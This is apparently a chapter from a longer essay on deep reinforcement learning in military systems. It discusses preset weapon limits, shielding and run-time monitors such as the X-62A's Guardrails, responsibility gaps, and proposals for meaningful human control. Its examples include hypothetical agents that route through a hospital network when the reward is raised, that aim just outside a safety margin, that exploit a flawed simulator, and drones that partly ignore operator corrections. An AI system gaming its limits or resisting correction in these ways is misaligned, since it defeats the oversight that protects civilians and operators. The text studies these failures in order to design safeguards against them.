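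Boulanin and colleagues recommend combining limits on the weapon, limits on its surroundings and human supervision during the attack. The first two can work even without human supervision.

| Limit | Example | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Type of target | Only tanks | The crew may be trying to surrender |
| Area | A stretch of empty desert | Civilians may drive into it |
| Duration | Active for 15 minutes | The situation may change in five |
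| Effects | Two small missiles | Both may hit the wrong vehicle |
| Surroundings | A zone closed to civilian ships, with warnings | A ship may miss the warning |
| Fail-safe | Return or self-destruct outside the area | The weapon may misjudge its own position |

Limits on time and area support each other. A drone that flies at 100 kilometres an hour can travel 200 kilometres in two hours but only 17 in ten minutes, so the shorter time limit reduces the area it can reach by more than 99%. Armed forces already restrict sea mines, anti-vehicle mines and air-defence systems in similar ways, and none of these needs a learned policy. Limits built into the weapon also keep working if an enemy jams the radio link and cuts off the supervisor.

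At a workshop in June 2019, the project examined fictional weapons on land, at sea and in the air, and found no combination of limits that suited every case. For weapons aimed at objects, Boulanin and colleagues think that limits on the weapon and its surroundings might occasionally be enough without a supervisor. They consider this unlikely for weapons aimed at people, because a soldier can surrender or be wounded at any moment and is then legally protected.

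Van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues (2023), in *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams*, point out that people have more time to think before an operation but know less about the situation in which the weapon will act. They also show how a limit can be too vague to constrain a system much. A guided torpedo carries out a decision that people made at launch. A mine that explodes when it recognises the sound of a certain kind of ship leaves a little more undecided. An uncrewed vessel ordered to neutralise whatever it classifies as a threat leaves so much undecided that it is doubtful whether people have made the decision at all.

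It is also unclear how far the law already requires such limits. SIPRI's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2021) describes parts of this question as disputed or underexplored. Løvold (2026) reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that a UN conference in November 2026 agreed only to "elaborate" a new instrument.

### Limits inside the software

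Engineers can also put limits into the software. Constrained reinforcement learning does this during training, by giving the agent a cost to keep within an allowance as well as a reward to maximise:

maximise E[G] subject to E[C] ≤ d

G is the return, C is the total cost of an operation and d is the allowance. A common method subtracts a penalty from the return for each unit of cost, and automatically raises the penalty while the agent exceeds its allowance.

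In the earlier example of a cyber agent that reached a military server through a hospital's network, the designers had to guess how large a penalty would deter it. They could instead count a cost of 1 for each operation that touches a hospital machine and set the allowance at 0.01. The hospital route is worth 60 and the other route 10, so training would raise the penalty to about 50, which makes the two routes worth the same. If somebody raised the reward to 100 and retrained the agent, the penalty would rise to about 83. The limit would therefore still hold after the change that made the fixed penalty of 55 too small.

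If the agent is allowed to use the hospital route in one operation out of every 100, the best policy would use it that often, because the route still earns more reward. Setting the allowance at zero would help, but training controls only how often the agent uses the route on average, and only in the training environment. It can't guarantee that the agent will avoid the hospital in its next real operation.

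Shielding gives a firmer guarantee. A shield is a separate, checked filter that removes forbidden actions before the policy can choose them, so no reward could outweigh a ban on touching hospital machines. A shield could also remove any order from the Army's simulated commander to attack towards an area that contains a town.

A shield that checks only the system's current state may act too late. An aircraft in a steep dive at 310 metres hasn't yet broken a rule against flying below 300 metres, but it can no longer pull up in time to avoid breaking it.

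### Taking over while there is still time

Run-time assurance deals with this problem by pairing the learned controller with a simple, checked monitor and a recovery manoeuvre. Suppose an aircraft must stay above 300 metres, and its recovery manoeuvre, which levels the wings and pulls up, loses 250 metres. The monitor has to take over at

300 + 250 = 550 metres

Above 550 metres, the policy can take any action. At 550 metres, the monitor disconnects it, regardless of what action it was about to take or why. The engineers have to check the monitor, the recovery manoeuvre and the sensors, but they don't have to understand the neural network.

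The 250 metres lost in recovery is a prediction, and the guarantee depends on its accuracy. If the aircraft is descending at 100 metres a second and the monitor takes half a second to react, the aircraft loses another 50 metres, so the takeover height should be 600 metres. If the aircraft is heavier than the engineers assumed and the recovery loses 320 metres, a takeover at 550 metres leaves it at 230 metres, below the limit. Recovering from a steeper dive also takes more height, so a good monitor keeps recalculating the height at which it must act.

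The F-16 already has a system of this kind to stop pilots from flying into the ground, and it doesn't depend on machine learning. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, describe a gentler version called Guardrails, which takes over gradually. It predicts what would happen if the recovery began now, and calculates how much room would be left at the worst point. Call this margin m. The share of control that goes to the recovery manoeuvre is

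s = e^(−βm)

where β sets how sharply the system reacts. The operator's command gets the remaining share, 1 − s. In the example above, with β at 0.02 per metre, the recovery manoeuvre would have less than 1% of the control at 800 metres, 14% at 650, 37% at 600 and all of it at 550.

Singletary and colleagues tested Guardrails on the X-62A in September 2024. The operator was a human pilot, not a deep RL agent, and was told to try to break the limits. In one test, the pilot tried to climb through a ceiling of 22,700 feet and then dive through a floor of 18,700 feet. In others, the pilot flew at a geofence, a virtual boundary around closed airspace, and repeatedly banked towards it while Guardrails turned the aircraft away.

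The aircraft completed all 14 tests and stayed within its height and area limits. It exceeded its acceleration limit by fractions of a g because Guardrails used a simplified model of how quickly the aircraft responds to its controls. The aircraft also bobbed up and down near its minimum height as control shifted between the pilot and the recovery manoeuvre.

Fourteen tests without a failure would, on their own, be compatible with a failure rate of up to 19%. The stronger evidence is a mathematical proof that a model of the aircraft will stay within its limits under almost any commands, including deliberately bad ones. In principle, it makes no difference whether a person or a neural network gives those commands. The model treats the aircraft as a single point and ignores wind, so the flights were needed to find out whether it was close enough to the real aircraft.

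*Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) also provides some evidence with reinforcement learning. It placed a related monitor over a neural network in a simulation of the X-62A. Developers had used reinforcement learning to train the network to fly straight and level, so the monitor had to supply the manoeuvre that avoided an approaching aircraft. Flying level is much easier than air combat, but the monitor's job would be similar in both.

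### What the X-62A's safety systems recorded

When AI agents began flying the X-62A in December 2022, the aircraft already had a system of "safety trips" from the late 1990s. The system monitors more than 200 limits, according to The Air Current, an aviation publication. When the aircraft approaches one, the system disconnects the experimental controller, stabilises the aircraft and hands control to a safety pilot. Bill Gray, the chief test pilot, said that after a trip "things still look like they're going bad initially". But he said the system protected the aircraft well enough to let "completely unproven robots" fly it at no more than the normal risk.

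At least some of those robots were deep RL agents. Shield AI's *Autonomy for the World*, the company's own account, says its agents practised millions of simulated dogfights a day. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications* reports that the simulations at first had no rule against overloading the airframe, and that the team added one before the live flights. An agent can't learn to avoid damage that its simulator doesn't model, so a separate monitor that doesn't depend on what the agent learned helps.

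The team also set limits on the exercise itself. Shield AI lists descending below 10,000 feet or coming within 1,000 feet of another aircraft as grounds for stopping a fight. Test pilots complained that the agent was too aggressive when closing in for a gunshot, so engineers limited how fast it could approach at a given range and retrained it.

The published results are good. Edwards Air Force Base reports that the safety pilots never used the switch that disconnects the AI during the 2023 dogfights. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, they hadn't needed to take control in the earlier flights either. The aircraft never violated human norms for safe flight, according to a DARPA video cited in Breaking Defense's *In a ‘world first,’ DARPA project demonstrates AI dogfighting in real jet*.

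None of these accounts gives the number of automatic safety trips, though. A trip disconnects the AI without any action by the pilot, so a pilot who never chose to take control might still have been given it. The number of trips would show how often the agents approached a limit. An uneventful flight is also weak evidence that the monitor works, because the monitor may never have been needed. The Guardrails tests are better evidence because the pilot kept trying to breach the limits.

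Another advantage of the safety trips is that the monitor stays the same when a policy is retrained, even though retraining can make the policy's old test results out of date. The U.S. Air Force's *DoD artificial intelligence agents successfully pilot fighter jet* quotes an official who said the team could update an agent from flight data and fly it again within hours without safety problems. Probably the best practical argument for run-time assurance is that engineers can keep a monitor they have already checked while changing a policy they can't fully check.

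Kohler reports in *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* that the X-62A was used in April 2026 to test rules that stop autonomous vehicles from breaking operational limits set by their users. Lockheed Martin's missile-evasion tests included a monitor that checks whether an agent flies as it did in simulation, according to The Aviationist (2026). If the monitor works, it could warn a pilot of distribution shift before the aircraft gets near any limit.

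All of this protected the aircraft and the people near it. The 2022 and 2023 flights used simulated weapons or mock fights, so no monitor had to determine whether a target was lawful. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that the X-62A hadn't flown against uncooperative adversaries or in contested conditions. An enemy could defeat a geofence by feeding a false position to the navigation system, without having to manipulate the policy.

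### Rules that a monitor cannot check

A monitor can enforce a minimum altitude of 300 metres because an altimeter measures height and the limit is unambiguous. No instrument measures surrender in the same way. Developers could train a network to recognise raised hands or a white flag and block the weapon from firing when it detects either. That might save lives, but the limit would then depend on another learned network with its own errors. The law also protects a soldier too badly wounded to raise an arm, whom the network might confuse with one lying in ambush.

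The law of war also forbids attacks whose expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage. A fixed cap of five civilian deaths per attack would be easy to program but would not match this rule, because five deaths may be excessive for destroying a lorry but not for stopping guns that are shelling a city. No sensor counts the people inside a building, so the software would also be comparing the cap with its own estimate of the deaths.

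Van Diggelen and colleagues recount a case from a US colonel who fought in Afghanistan. Taliban fighters were shooting at American soldiers from the roof of a small apartment building, and nobody knew whether families were inside. The soldiers could destroy the building, go in after the fighters or withdraw. Limits on height, area and time don't help in choosing between these options.

A ban on bombing apartment buildings would remove one of them. People can often replace a standard that no sensor can measure with a stricter one that a sensor can, for example by allowing a weapon to attack only ships, and only inside a closed zone. The stricter rule will sometimes block a lawful attack, and in the Afghan case soldiers might die as a result. Whoever sets the rule has to accept these consequences in advance, without knowing who is in the building.

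Such a rule also needs a margin, for the same reason that the aircraft's monitor acts at 550 metres instead of 300. If a missile may miss by 20 metres and its blast reaches 200, its aim point must be at least 220 metres from a hospital. Designers should expect a reward-maximising agent to aim 221 metres from the hospital if the most valuable target is there.

### Networks and plans

Operators can also set a boundary for a cyber agent by listing the networks it may enter and using a separate filter to block its traffic to any other address. This boundary is easy to check, and checking it doesn't require knowing the agent's reasons. But the harm depends on what the machines at the listed addresses do, which the list doesn't describe. A listed server might also run a hospital's booking system, or pass a damaging file to a partner network as part of its normal work. An address may also belong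 to someone else by next month.

A recovery manoeuvre is harder to find for a cyber agent than for an aircraft, which can usually return to level flight and be safe for a while. An attacking agent that stops halfway may leave a database half altered, or leave behind code that somebody else can use. A defending agent is easier to limit, since its operators can forbid it to isolate certain servers and can usually reconnect any others it isolates. The monitor would still need an up-to-date list of the servers that matter, which may change during a war.

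Planning tools produce advice, so they have no physical boundary. A filter can reject a plan that sends troops through a protected site, uses more fuel than the army has or leaves no reserve, but it can't check what the plan will cause once an enemy responds. There is also no equivalent of taking over at 550 metres, because the monitor can't take control from a general who has been convinced by a bad plan.

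A filter could even make the general too confident. If the screen shows that a plan passed 40 checks, she may conclude that the plan is good, when passing means only that it breaks none of the 40 rules.

### Authority over the range of actions

Limits set before use largely avoid the problem Dwyer describes, because people set them before the machine produces any output. Nobody has to translate the network's reasons, and the limits work even when the operator is too slow, too trusting or absent. For an aircraft's height or a weapon's area of operation, they are a good answer to Dwyer, and a better one than asking an officer to approve each action. However, people control only the range of possible actions, and the system chooses within it.

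How much control a commander gives up by relying on preset limits depends on which actions those limits allow. The rules of Go act as a perfect shield, ruling out every illegal move, yet AlphaGo still surprised observers with Move 37. The surprise was harmless because the worst legal move in Go only loses a game. A commander could test a weapon's limits by supposing that it takes the worst action they allow and asking whether she could accept and defend the result. She could often answer this without understanding the weapon's learned policy. She may well be able to accept the worst result from a weapon that can fire only at fast incoming missiles over an empty sea, but almost certainly not from one that can attack people in a town. For a campaign plan, she may be unable to say what the worst result would be.

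Whoever sets the limits would have to consider sequences of actions as well as single ones. A hundred intrusions into listed networks might each be acceptable, but together they could convince an enemy that a major attack had begun, the kind of escalation Dwyer worries about. A cap on the number of intrusions would reduce this risk, though nobody knows what number would alarm a particular enemy.

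Tighter limits also reduce what deep RL can contribute. A rule against sending tanks into towns without infantry would block many foolish plans, but it would also block the tank plan in Simpson's example, which might have won the bridge.

Limits can also drift, as Dwyer expects an army's norms to do. A commander whose drones have flown 1,000 missions under a 15-minute limit without an accident will be tempted to try 30 minutes, and her successor may try an hour. Each extension might look reasonable given the record, even though that record comes entirely from shorter flights.

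## Moving responsibility to those who design, approve and deploy

Suppose an autonomous drone with a deep RL policy has passed its tests and stays within its preset limits, but attacks an ambulance and kills the crew. The operator followed the manual, the commander sent the drone where the manual allowed, the testers ran every required trial, and the engineers followed accepted practice. Nobody foresaw the attack or had time to stop it. It may be unfair to blame any of them for the deaths.

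Philosophers call this a responsibility gap, and they were writing about it before deep RL. Andreas Matthias described it in 2004, arguing that the makers and operators of a learning machine can't predict what it will do and so can't fairly be blamed for it. Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to future autonomous weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). He considered the programmers, the commanding officer and the machine, and found reasons to excuse each. He concluded that using such weapons would be unethical, because a just war requires that someone can answer for the deaths of civilians.

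The gap may be narrower than they thought, because people can foresee a rate of failure without foreseeing any particular failure. Suppose the officials who approved the drone knew that up to 0.1% of its attacks might hit something protected, and expected the army to use it 10,000 times. They accepted that it might hit something protected about ten times, even if they couldn't have predicted that one of those targets would be an ambulance. This argument doesn't apply if the tests missed the cause of the failure, such as a new enemy tactic. The officials would then have to answer for how thoroughly they had looked for such causes.

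### Responsibility without blame

Simpson extends the problem to people in the loop. In his example of a gun that engages 1,000 targets in five seconds, the operator has to hold down a button throughout. She formally approves every shot but can't judge any of them. Simpson calls this arrangement exploitative, and thinks a military might find it useful because it could punish the operator for an illegal strike and avoid responsibility as an organisation.

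A commander with all day to consider the software's plan can be in a similar position. If the plan shows "unpredictable brilliance", it contradicts the principles she would normally use to judge it, and she can rely only on the software's general reliability. Establishing that reliability is mainly the job of the people who developed, bought and approved the software. Simpson argues that responsibility passes mainly to them if she uses the software as instructed. He applies this to ordinary recommendations too, since she relies on the same approval for those. She would also lose the credit for a victory, and he expects a "post-heroic" era in which soldiers still show leadership under fire but generals do not.

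Simpson holds that some person or organisation is always responsible, but that there isn't always someone to blame. Roughly, someone can have to answer for an outcome without having done anything wrong. Officials may have been right to approve a weapon that later kills a civilian by mistake, if the expected benefits justified the risk. For approval to be right, he requires that an army with autonomous weapons put civilians at less risk than it would without them, and that the risk be as low as the technology allows. The army also may not protect its own soldiers by shifting danger onto civilians.

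Simpson's view that commanders can have a duty to follow the software rests partly on a comparison with medicine. A patient may refuse a treatment that nobody can explain, even if this worsens her chances, because the life at risk is her own. A commander decides about other people's lives, so he thinks she isn't free to accept worse results for them just to have a plan she can explain.

This is a good argument against demanding an explanation for its own sake, but a commander may also want one to check the plan for mistakes. In that case she isn't giving up a better result, because she doesn't yet know which plan is better.

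### What remains for the commander

Critics object that this shift strips command of its responsibility. *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* (2026) warns that AI can act as a "moral car wash", letting leaders experience violence as technically authorised rather than as their own act. It opposes a general ban on military AI and argues instead that armed forces should reassert the responsibilities of command, which it considers inalienable.

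Simpson's rule would also change the commander's own risk of blame. At present, she can defend rejecting a strange plan by accepted military standards. If she were protected from blame only when she followed the software, she would have a reason to accept every plan, including those she had good grounds to doubt. She would probably reject a smaller share of bad recommendations, so her judgement would protect the army less.

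The law of war gives commanders more duties than Simpson's account suggests. The 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, which Hua cites for the duty of constant care, also requires "those who plan or decide upon an attack" to take precautions. The United States hasn't joined that treaty, but its military manual also requires feasible precautions.

One precaution is to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. The officials who approved the software two years earlier can't do this, because they don't know who is in the building tonight. The commander may be able to find out, even without knowing why the software selected the building, and the earlier approval doesn't excuse her from checking.

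The commander must also apply the rule against excessive harm to civilians, which is much harder if the software doesn't show the reasons for its plan. In Simpson's tank example, the commander isn't told that the plan would open the bridge, so she can't weigh that advantage against the harm to civilians who live nearby. She could rely on the software's record of keeping civilian deaths low, but a good average doesn't establish that this attack is lawful. Before she could responsibly approve a plan that endangers civilians, the software would have to display the predicted advantage and harm in terms she can check. The case for following an unexplained plan is stronger when the only people at risk are soldiers under her command.

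DiNapoli gives an example in which the problem is the machine's timing. An armed Reaper drone follows enemy fighters through a crowded city. It waits until they turn into a quieter street, then fires, killing them and several civilians. One block further on, the fighters would have been in a clearing with no civilians. DiNapoli thinks the strike was lawful but that a human might have waited. That the strike was lawful is doubtful, because waiting looks like a feasible precaution if the delay would have had no drawback.

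Formal rules may not determine whether the commander feels responsible. *Conscientious Centaurs*, a theoretical article, suggests that soldiers who work closely with a machine may come to feel morally responsible for what it does by itself, and may suffer as a result. An officer might still feel that she killed a civilian even if the army told her that the people who approved the software were responsible for his death.

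### The crew of the John S. McCain

An institution that can't tell who is to blame may blame whoever was nearest. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares this person to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. The human operator of an automated system can absorb the blame and protect the technology, even if nobody planned it that way.

One of her own cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve stuck open and let cooling water drain away. The operators had no direct display of the water level in a crucial tank, and the gauge they used instead misled them. They concluded that too much water was flowing and shut off the remaining pumps. Newspapers blamed human error, although the plant's managers had known for weeks about the clogged pipe that workers were clearing when the accident began.

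The crew of the John S. McCain was in a similar position in 2017. According to Naval Safety Command's *USS John S. McCain (DDG 56) Collision*, the captain noticed at 5:19 a.m. that the helmsman was struggling to manage the steering and the engines together. The captain ordered a second sailor, the lee helmsman, to take over the throttles while the helmsman kept the steering. But the steering also moved to the lee helmsman's station, and the helmsman thought the ship had lost steering altogether. The ship hit a tanker at 5:24.

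The controls were on touch screens. Riviera's *Touchscreens pinpointed as the cause of the collision* quotes the investigators' finding that operators can miss important feedback when they can't feel a mechanical control or clearly see its position. The steering was also in a backup mode that let one station take control without the other's agreement.

Some of the blame the crew received was fair. They failed to follow the emergency procedure for lost steering, which included warning nearby ships, and the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision between US Navy Destroyer John S McCain and Tanker Alnic MC* lists this as a contributing factor. But it identifies the probable cause as the Navy's lack of effective oversight, which led to insufficient training and inadequate procedures. The crew's equipment and training made their mistakes more likely.

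Professional Mariner reports that the captain pleaded guilty to negligence in May 2018. In August 2019, officials announced that the Navy would replace the touch screens on its destroyers with mechanical controls. Rear Admiral Bill Galinis called the helm system "just overly complex", according to Washington Examiner's *Navy to remove touchscreen controls from destroyers*. The Navy treated the captain's part in the accident as an offence and the design as a fault to fix.

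Investigators could find the fault because engineers could compare what the screen displayed with what the steering was doing. After a deep RL planner recommends a disastrous campaign, investigators may find nothing so definite, and the clearest fact they have may be that the commander signed the plan.

### Who must understand what

*Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* warns that a human added at the end of a decision can be "ornamental rather than meaningful". It describes life-cycle models of control, which include the people who develop, test, use, evaluate and retire a system. Several proposals use such a model, or at least move some of the work away from the moment of approval.

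| Proposal | Who acts, and when | What they must know |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking and tracing | Designers before use, and at least one designer or user who can answer for the result | What the system can do, what it may cause, and that others may fairly hold them to account |
| DiNapoli's test | Designers and testers before use, operators and supervisors during it | Enough for their own job to understand and shape outcomes |
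| Meaningful human command | A commander, before each mission and whenever the machine reports a problem | The purpose, the limits, the acceptable risk and the machine's abilities |
| Certification | Certifiers, before use | How well the system performed, and in what conditions |
| Five-institution framework | Developers, buyers, commanders, regulators and international bodies, before, during and after use | How well the machine follows instructions and accepts corrections |

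The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions in 2018, tracking and tracing. A system meets the tracking condition if its behaviour responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts about its environment. It meets the tracing condition if at least one person involved in its design or use understands what it can do and accepts that others may hold them to account for the results.

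Testers could check part of the tracking condition without translating a network's computations into human reasons. They could change one fact that ought to matter, such as replacing a warehouse with a clinic, and see whether the agent changes its plan. The cyber agent that avoided a hospital until somebody raised the reward for reaching its target would fail this test, because its avoidance depended on the size of the reward. But testers can vary only the facts they think of, so an agent could pass and still ignore something important.

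Tracing still requires someone to understand the system, but that person need not be the operator. If nobody understands what a deep RL planner might do, the condition fails and people don't have meaningful control over it. This is an advantage over proposals that assume a responsible person must exist somewhere. But the condition requires only one suitable person, so meeting it doesn't guarantee that the right person gets the blame. Engineers could have explained the McCain's steering, but that didn't help the sailors who were using it.

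### DiNapoli's test

DiNapoli argues that human control is generally meaningful if a human can "understand and shape" a system's outcomes. People can do this as designers and testers, as operators, or as supervisors, and less involvement at one stage requires more at another. He compares this to a father approaching a busy road with two small children, his own and a neighbour's. The father expects his own child to stop when told, because he has spent years teaching her, but he may need to grab the other child's hand.

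Three of the four earlier definitions of meaningful human control that DiNapoli compares require some ability to intervene while the weapon is operating. He thinks this is too strict, because armed forces already use defensive weapons that can act too fast for anyone to stop a particular shot. A person supervising a swarm of drones may also be unable to control each one. DiNapoli likens this to making popcorn, where nobody controls the individual kernels but anyone can stop the microwave when they start to burn. In war, however, the first sign of a problem may be a civilian death.

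The test would cover weapons and also software that finds and proposes targets. At Project Convergence, a 2020 demonstration of American military technology, one system combined data from many sources, another recognised threats and generated coordinates, and a third matched targets with weapons. All three used AI, though DiNapoli's account doesn't suggest that they were trained with reinforcement learning. Because none of them is a weapon, Directive 3000.09 doesn't cover them, and neither do the legal reviews that some governments carry out on new weapons. This is a problem for Simpson's account, because responsibility can't pass to the officials who approved a planning tool if no rule requires officials to approve it.

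DiNapoli requires different levels of understanding for different jobs. A soldier can fire a mortar without knowing Newton's physics, but the army would hesitate to issue a mortar whose developers didn't know how it worked. By this standard, a deep RL planner whose makers can't explain its choices seems to fail.

DiNapoli thinks extensive testing can get around this by supplying understanding even when people can't fully map a system's inner workings. The astronomer Johannes Kepler learned from observation how the planets move, decades before Newton explained why. The comparison works fairly well for an agent that steers an interceptor towards a missile, since missiles also obey known physics. It is much weaker for an agent that plans against an enemy, because an enemy, unlike a planet, can study the agent and change tactics.

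He also explains how blame would fall on the people who had control over what went wrong. In his example, a commander sends a drone to kill a man aged 30 to 40 in a blue hat, and it kills a civilian. If many such men were in the area, or the real target had no hat, the fault lies mainly with the commander and the intelligence staff. If the drone mistook a yellow hat for a blue one, the designers and testers may be at fault. If it could never tell blue from yellow and the commander didn't know this, the fault may lie with the people who trained the operators.

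Investigators could describe all of these errors afterwards if somebody kept good records. But a deep RL drone might identify the right man and then attack from an angle that brings a wall down on a family, because of a tendency in its policy that good testing didn't reveal. DiNapoli says that accountability "naturally flows" once a state has ensured meaningful control, yet here the state could have met his test honestly and there might still be nobody to blame.

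His reason for wanting humans involved is also hard to reconcile with control at the design stage. He thinks people are there to recognise the enemy's humanity, and that distance makes this harder. Yet he accepts that C-RAM can be under meaningful human control in fully automatic mode, because engineers wrote the rules it uses to identify threats. This recognition hardly matters when the target is a rocket, but for a weapon that attacks people, a test engineer would be even further from the enemy than the operator is.

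### Command instead of control

Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, argue that close supervision wastes the speed of autonomous machines and may be impossible when an enemy jams the radio. They would have officers use mission command, the approach many Western armies try to use with people. A superior sets the purpose, the limits and the acceptable risk, and the subordinate works out how to do the job. Hepworth and colleagues want a machine's designers and military users to shape the constraints and preferences that guide it, rather than try to predict everything it will do.

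In their fictional example, a commander sends a driverless vehicle to take a wounded soldier to surgery. The vehicle offers three routes, with estimates of speed and danger for each. The commander chooses a partly concealed one and orders the vehicle to report back with a recommendation if a detour would add more than 5% to the journey. A fallen tree forces a detour that would add 7%, and the vehicle's message fails to get through. The vehicle takes the detour anyway, and the commander approves it when the message arrives.

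On an hour's journey, the vehicle would have exceeded its allowance by just over a minute, and most commanders would be glad that it did. A weapon that treated a 15-minute time limit the same way would be much more worrying, because a preset limit loses its main advantage if the machine is allowed to relax it when it calculates that the mission requires more time.

According to Hepworth and colleagues, Devitt, who introduced the term "meaningful human command" in 2023, had a tighter arrangement in mind. Commanders would write advance directives on what a system may do in a range of situations, much as patients do for their future medical care. This is closer to the preset limits on a weapon's time and area, and has the same weakness with situations that nobody anticipated.

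The commander in the evacuation example has to understand the routes and their risks, but not the software. But the vehicle supplied the estimates, so someone must have established that they are usually right. Hepworth and colleagues assume that people trained, evaluated and certified the vehicle in the months before the mission. Those people therefore have to understand the software in the commander's place, although they need good test results instead of some of that understanding.

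Experience with a machine could also mislead its commander. Hepworth and colleagues imagine a supply vehicle that keeps following the platoon sergeant. The soldiers might decide that it has bonded with the sergeant, when in fact a quirk in its reward function has led it to prefer a familiar beacon. A commander who believed them might expect the vehicle to be loyal in a situation where the quirk made it behave differently.

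Hepworth and colleagues reject the idea of a responsibility gap, because a chain of human decisions always leads to a machine's deployment. They would hold the military unit as a whole accountable under existing rules and doctrine. This makes sense for correcting mistakes and paying compensation, but it is unclear which member of the unit would have to answer for a detour that killed the patient.

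### Certificates and scores

In 2019 the engineer Mary Cummings, a former Navy fighter pilot, proposed that governments require meaningful human certification of autonomous weapons instead of meaningful human control. People would have to show through rigorous testing that a weapon does its job better than humans would in similar circumstances.

A certifier of this kind doesn't need to understand individual outputs but does need to understand what the tests establish. For an agent that plans campaigns, the tests may establish too little to justify a certificate. Certification adds a named person to the testing process, who can refuse to sign and who takes on the responsibility that Simpson moves away from commanders.

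Certifiers have to pass on what they know to the people who use the system. If testers had learned that Wood's anti-tank weapon confuses bulldozers with tanks but left the warning in their files, its crew would be in the same position as the McCain's helmsman. Users' complaints also have to reach the certifier. After the McCain collision, Galinis said that complaints about the digital throttles were the most common feedback from the fleet, which a certifier would have wanted to hear much earlier.

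In *The Controllability Trap*, Sahoo (2026) divides responsibility for control among five kinds of institution. Developers build in the means of control, and procurement agencies test them before buying. Commanders maintain control during missions, national regulators audit compliance, and international bodies set norms and verify treaties. Their duties are preventive (reducing the chance of losing control), detective (identifying when control weakens) or corrective (restoring it). Sahoo designed the framework for agents built on language models and similar systems, not for deep RL agents trained to win battles.

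Much of it consists of measurements. One compares how much an agent changes its behaviour after a correction with how much the operator wanted it to change. If an operator orders a drone to stop watching a false target and the drone redirects only 40% of its sensor time, it scores 0.4. Sahoo would require at least 0.6 for moderate corrections and 0.9 for large ones, such as an order to abort. Another adds up the agent's hard-to-reverse actions, and the agent must pause for fresh authorisation when the total reaches a set limit.

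The framework combines six such measurements into a Control Quality Score, which equals the lowest of the six. In Sahoo's invented scenario, an enemy feeds false data to drones watching a river crossing, and one drone partly ignores a correction. The six values are 0.91, 0.67, 0.58, 0.71, 0.80 and 1.0. Their average is 0.78, which would call only for closer monitoring, but the lowest is 0.58, so the framework restricts the drones to reversible actions. Using the lowest value is a sensible way to prevent good communications from hiding a serious disagreement. The thresholds are still guesses, and Sahoo accepts that they need calibration with real data.

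An army could apply some of these scores to a deep RL system without understanding how the system works. Measuring whether it obeys a correction, for example, requires only a record of its behaviour. But a planner that accepts every correction can still recommend a terrible plan. The scores also measure disagreement between the agent and its operator without showing which of them is right. Aboard the Vincennes, Aegis was right about the airliner and the crew was wrong. Sahoo's framework would have required an agent in that position to flag the disagreement and present its evidence, which might have saved the passengers. But if the crew had still overridden the agent, it would normally have had to defer.

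An enemy could also feed the system misleading data to lower the scores, forcing the drones to restrict themselves when the army needs them most. Sahoo calls this "denial-of-governance." Commanders under that pressure might start to ignore the restrictions, much as people ignore an alarm that keeps going off.

With five institutions, each may also assume that another has done the checking. If each independently missed a fifth of dangerous faults, only about three in 10,000 would get past all five. But if the other four relied on the developer's test report, a fifth would get through. The institutions checking a deep RL campaign planner might all depend on the same simulator, and so all miss that the planner had learned to exploit a flaw in it.

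## Refusing or prohibiting systems whose effects cannot be foreseen

An army can also decide not to use a system that it can't explain, test well enough or limit. Dwyer's recommendation in his chapter for Cristiano and colleagues allows for this. He asks armed forces to "incorporate the doubt" about a deep RL system's computations when they consider using it, and to assess whether it is sensible to involve such a system in conflict at all.

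The output usually doesn't show this doubt. A neural network reduces many uncertain estimates to one action, and the officer sees only the action. The network defender described earlier chose to watch an intruder because it estimated the chance of tracing the intruder's other footholds at 0.6. Suppose its designers would admit that the chance against a foreign intelligence service could be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.7. Waiting is then worth between 2.7 and 6.3, compared with 4 for isolating the server, so either action could be better. The officer would have a reason to make her own enquiries if she saw that range, but not if she saw only the word "wait".

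Dwyer also wants people to trace an output back to the data, assumptions and people behind it. For the figure of 0.6, they would ask who designed the simulated intruders, which real attacks served as models, and who set the reward for a successful trace. This doesn't require translating the network's weights into human reasons, so it is consistent with Dwyer's premises. He warns that data from outside war can shape decisions in war. If the designers had modelled the intruders on criminal gangs, for example, the agent would apply in war a level of patience it had learned from simulated thieves.

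Dwyer takes the idea of a trace from the philosopher Jacques Derrida and thinks nobody can complete one. Tracing can therefore give an army reasons to doubt a system, but it can't clear the system for use. Dwyer doesn't say how much doubt should rule a system out, which makes his advice hard to apply to a particular purchase.

### Actions that nobody understands yet

Dwyer asks whether anyone should ever take an action that "cannot be understood now", and leaves the question open. A rule against such actions would forbid very different things depending on whether it required people to understand the system's reasons or the action's effects.

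| Case | If people must understand the reasons | If people must foresee the effects |
|---|---|---|
| A deep RL agent steers an interceptor at missiles over an empty sea | Forbidden | Allowed |
| A deep RL agent picks its own route through a foreign network | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Software recommends Simpson's tank plan without giving reasons | Forbidden | Probably forbidden |
| Soldiers lay a simple pressure mine on a road that civilians use | Allowed | Forbidden |
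| Officers approve a strike on a school that their records call a military building | Allowed | Allowed, until somebody finds the error |

A rule against systems whose reasons cannot be understood would ban the interceptor, which endangers almost nobody, and allow the mine. A rule against systems whose effects cannot be foreseen gives better results in both cases. Neither rule would have prevented the strike in Minab, because the people who approved it thought they understood the target.

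The rule against systems whose effects cannot be foreseen needs narrowing. Commanders can rarely foresee whether an attack will succeed, so the rule as it stands would forbid most of what they do. A more reasonable rule would require a commander to be able to say beforehand what kinds of people and things the attack may harm, and roughly how many.

Refusing an action also has effects. If an agent recommends firing at an unidentified object ten seconds from a ship, the captain may not be able to foresee the effects of holding fire any better than those of firing. A ban on actions with unforeseeable effects gives no guidance when every option has them. Such a ban works best when waiting does little harm. For example, a staff that receives a strange result from a wargame can spend a month studying it. The ban would then mostly delay acting on the result until people understood it.

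### The argument from indiscriminate attack

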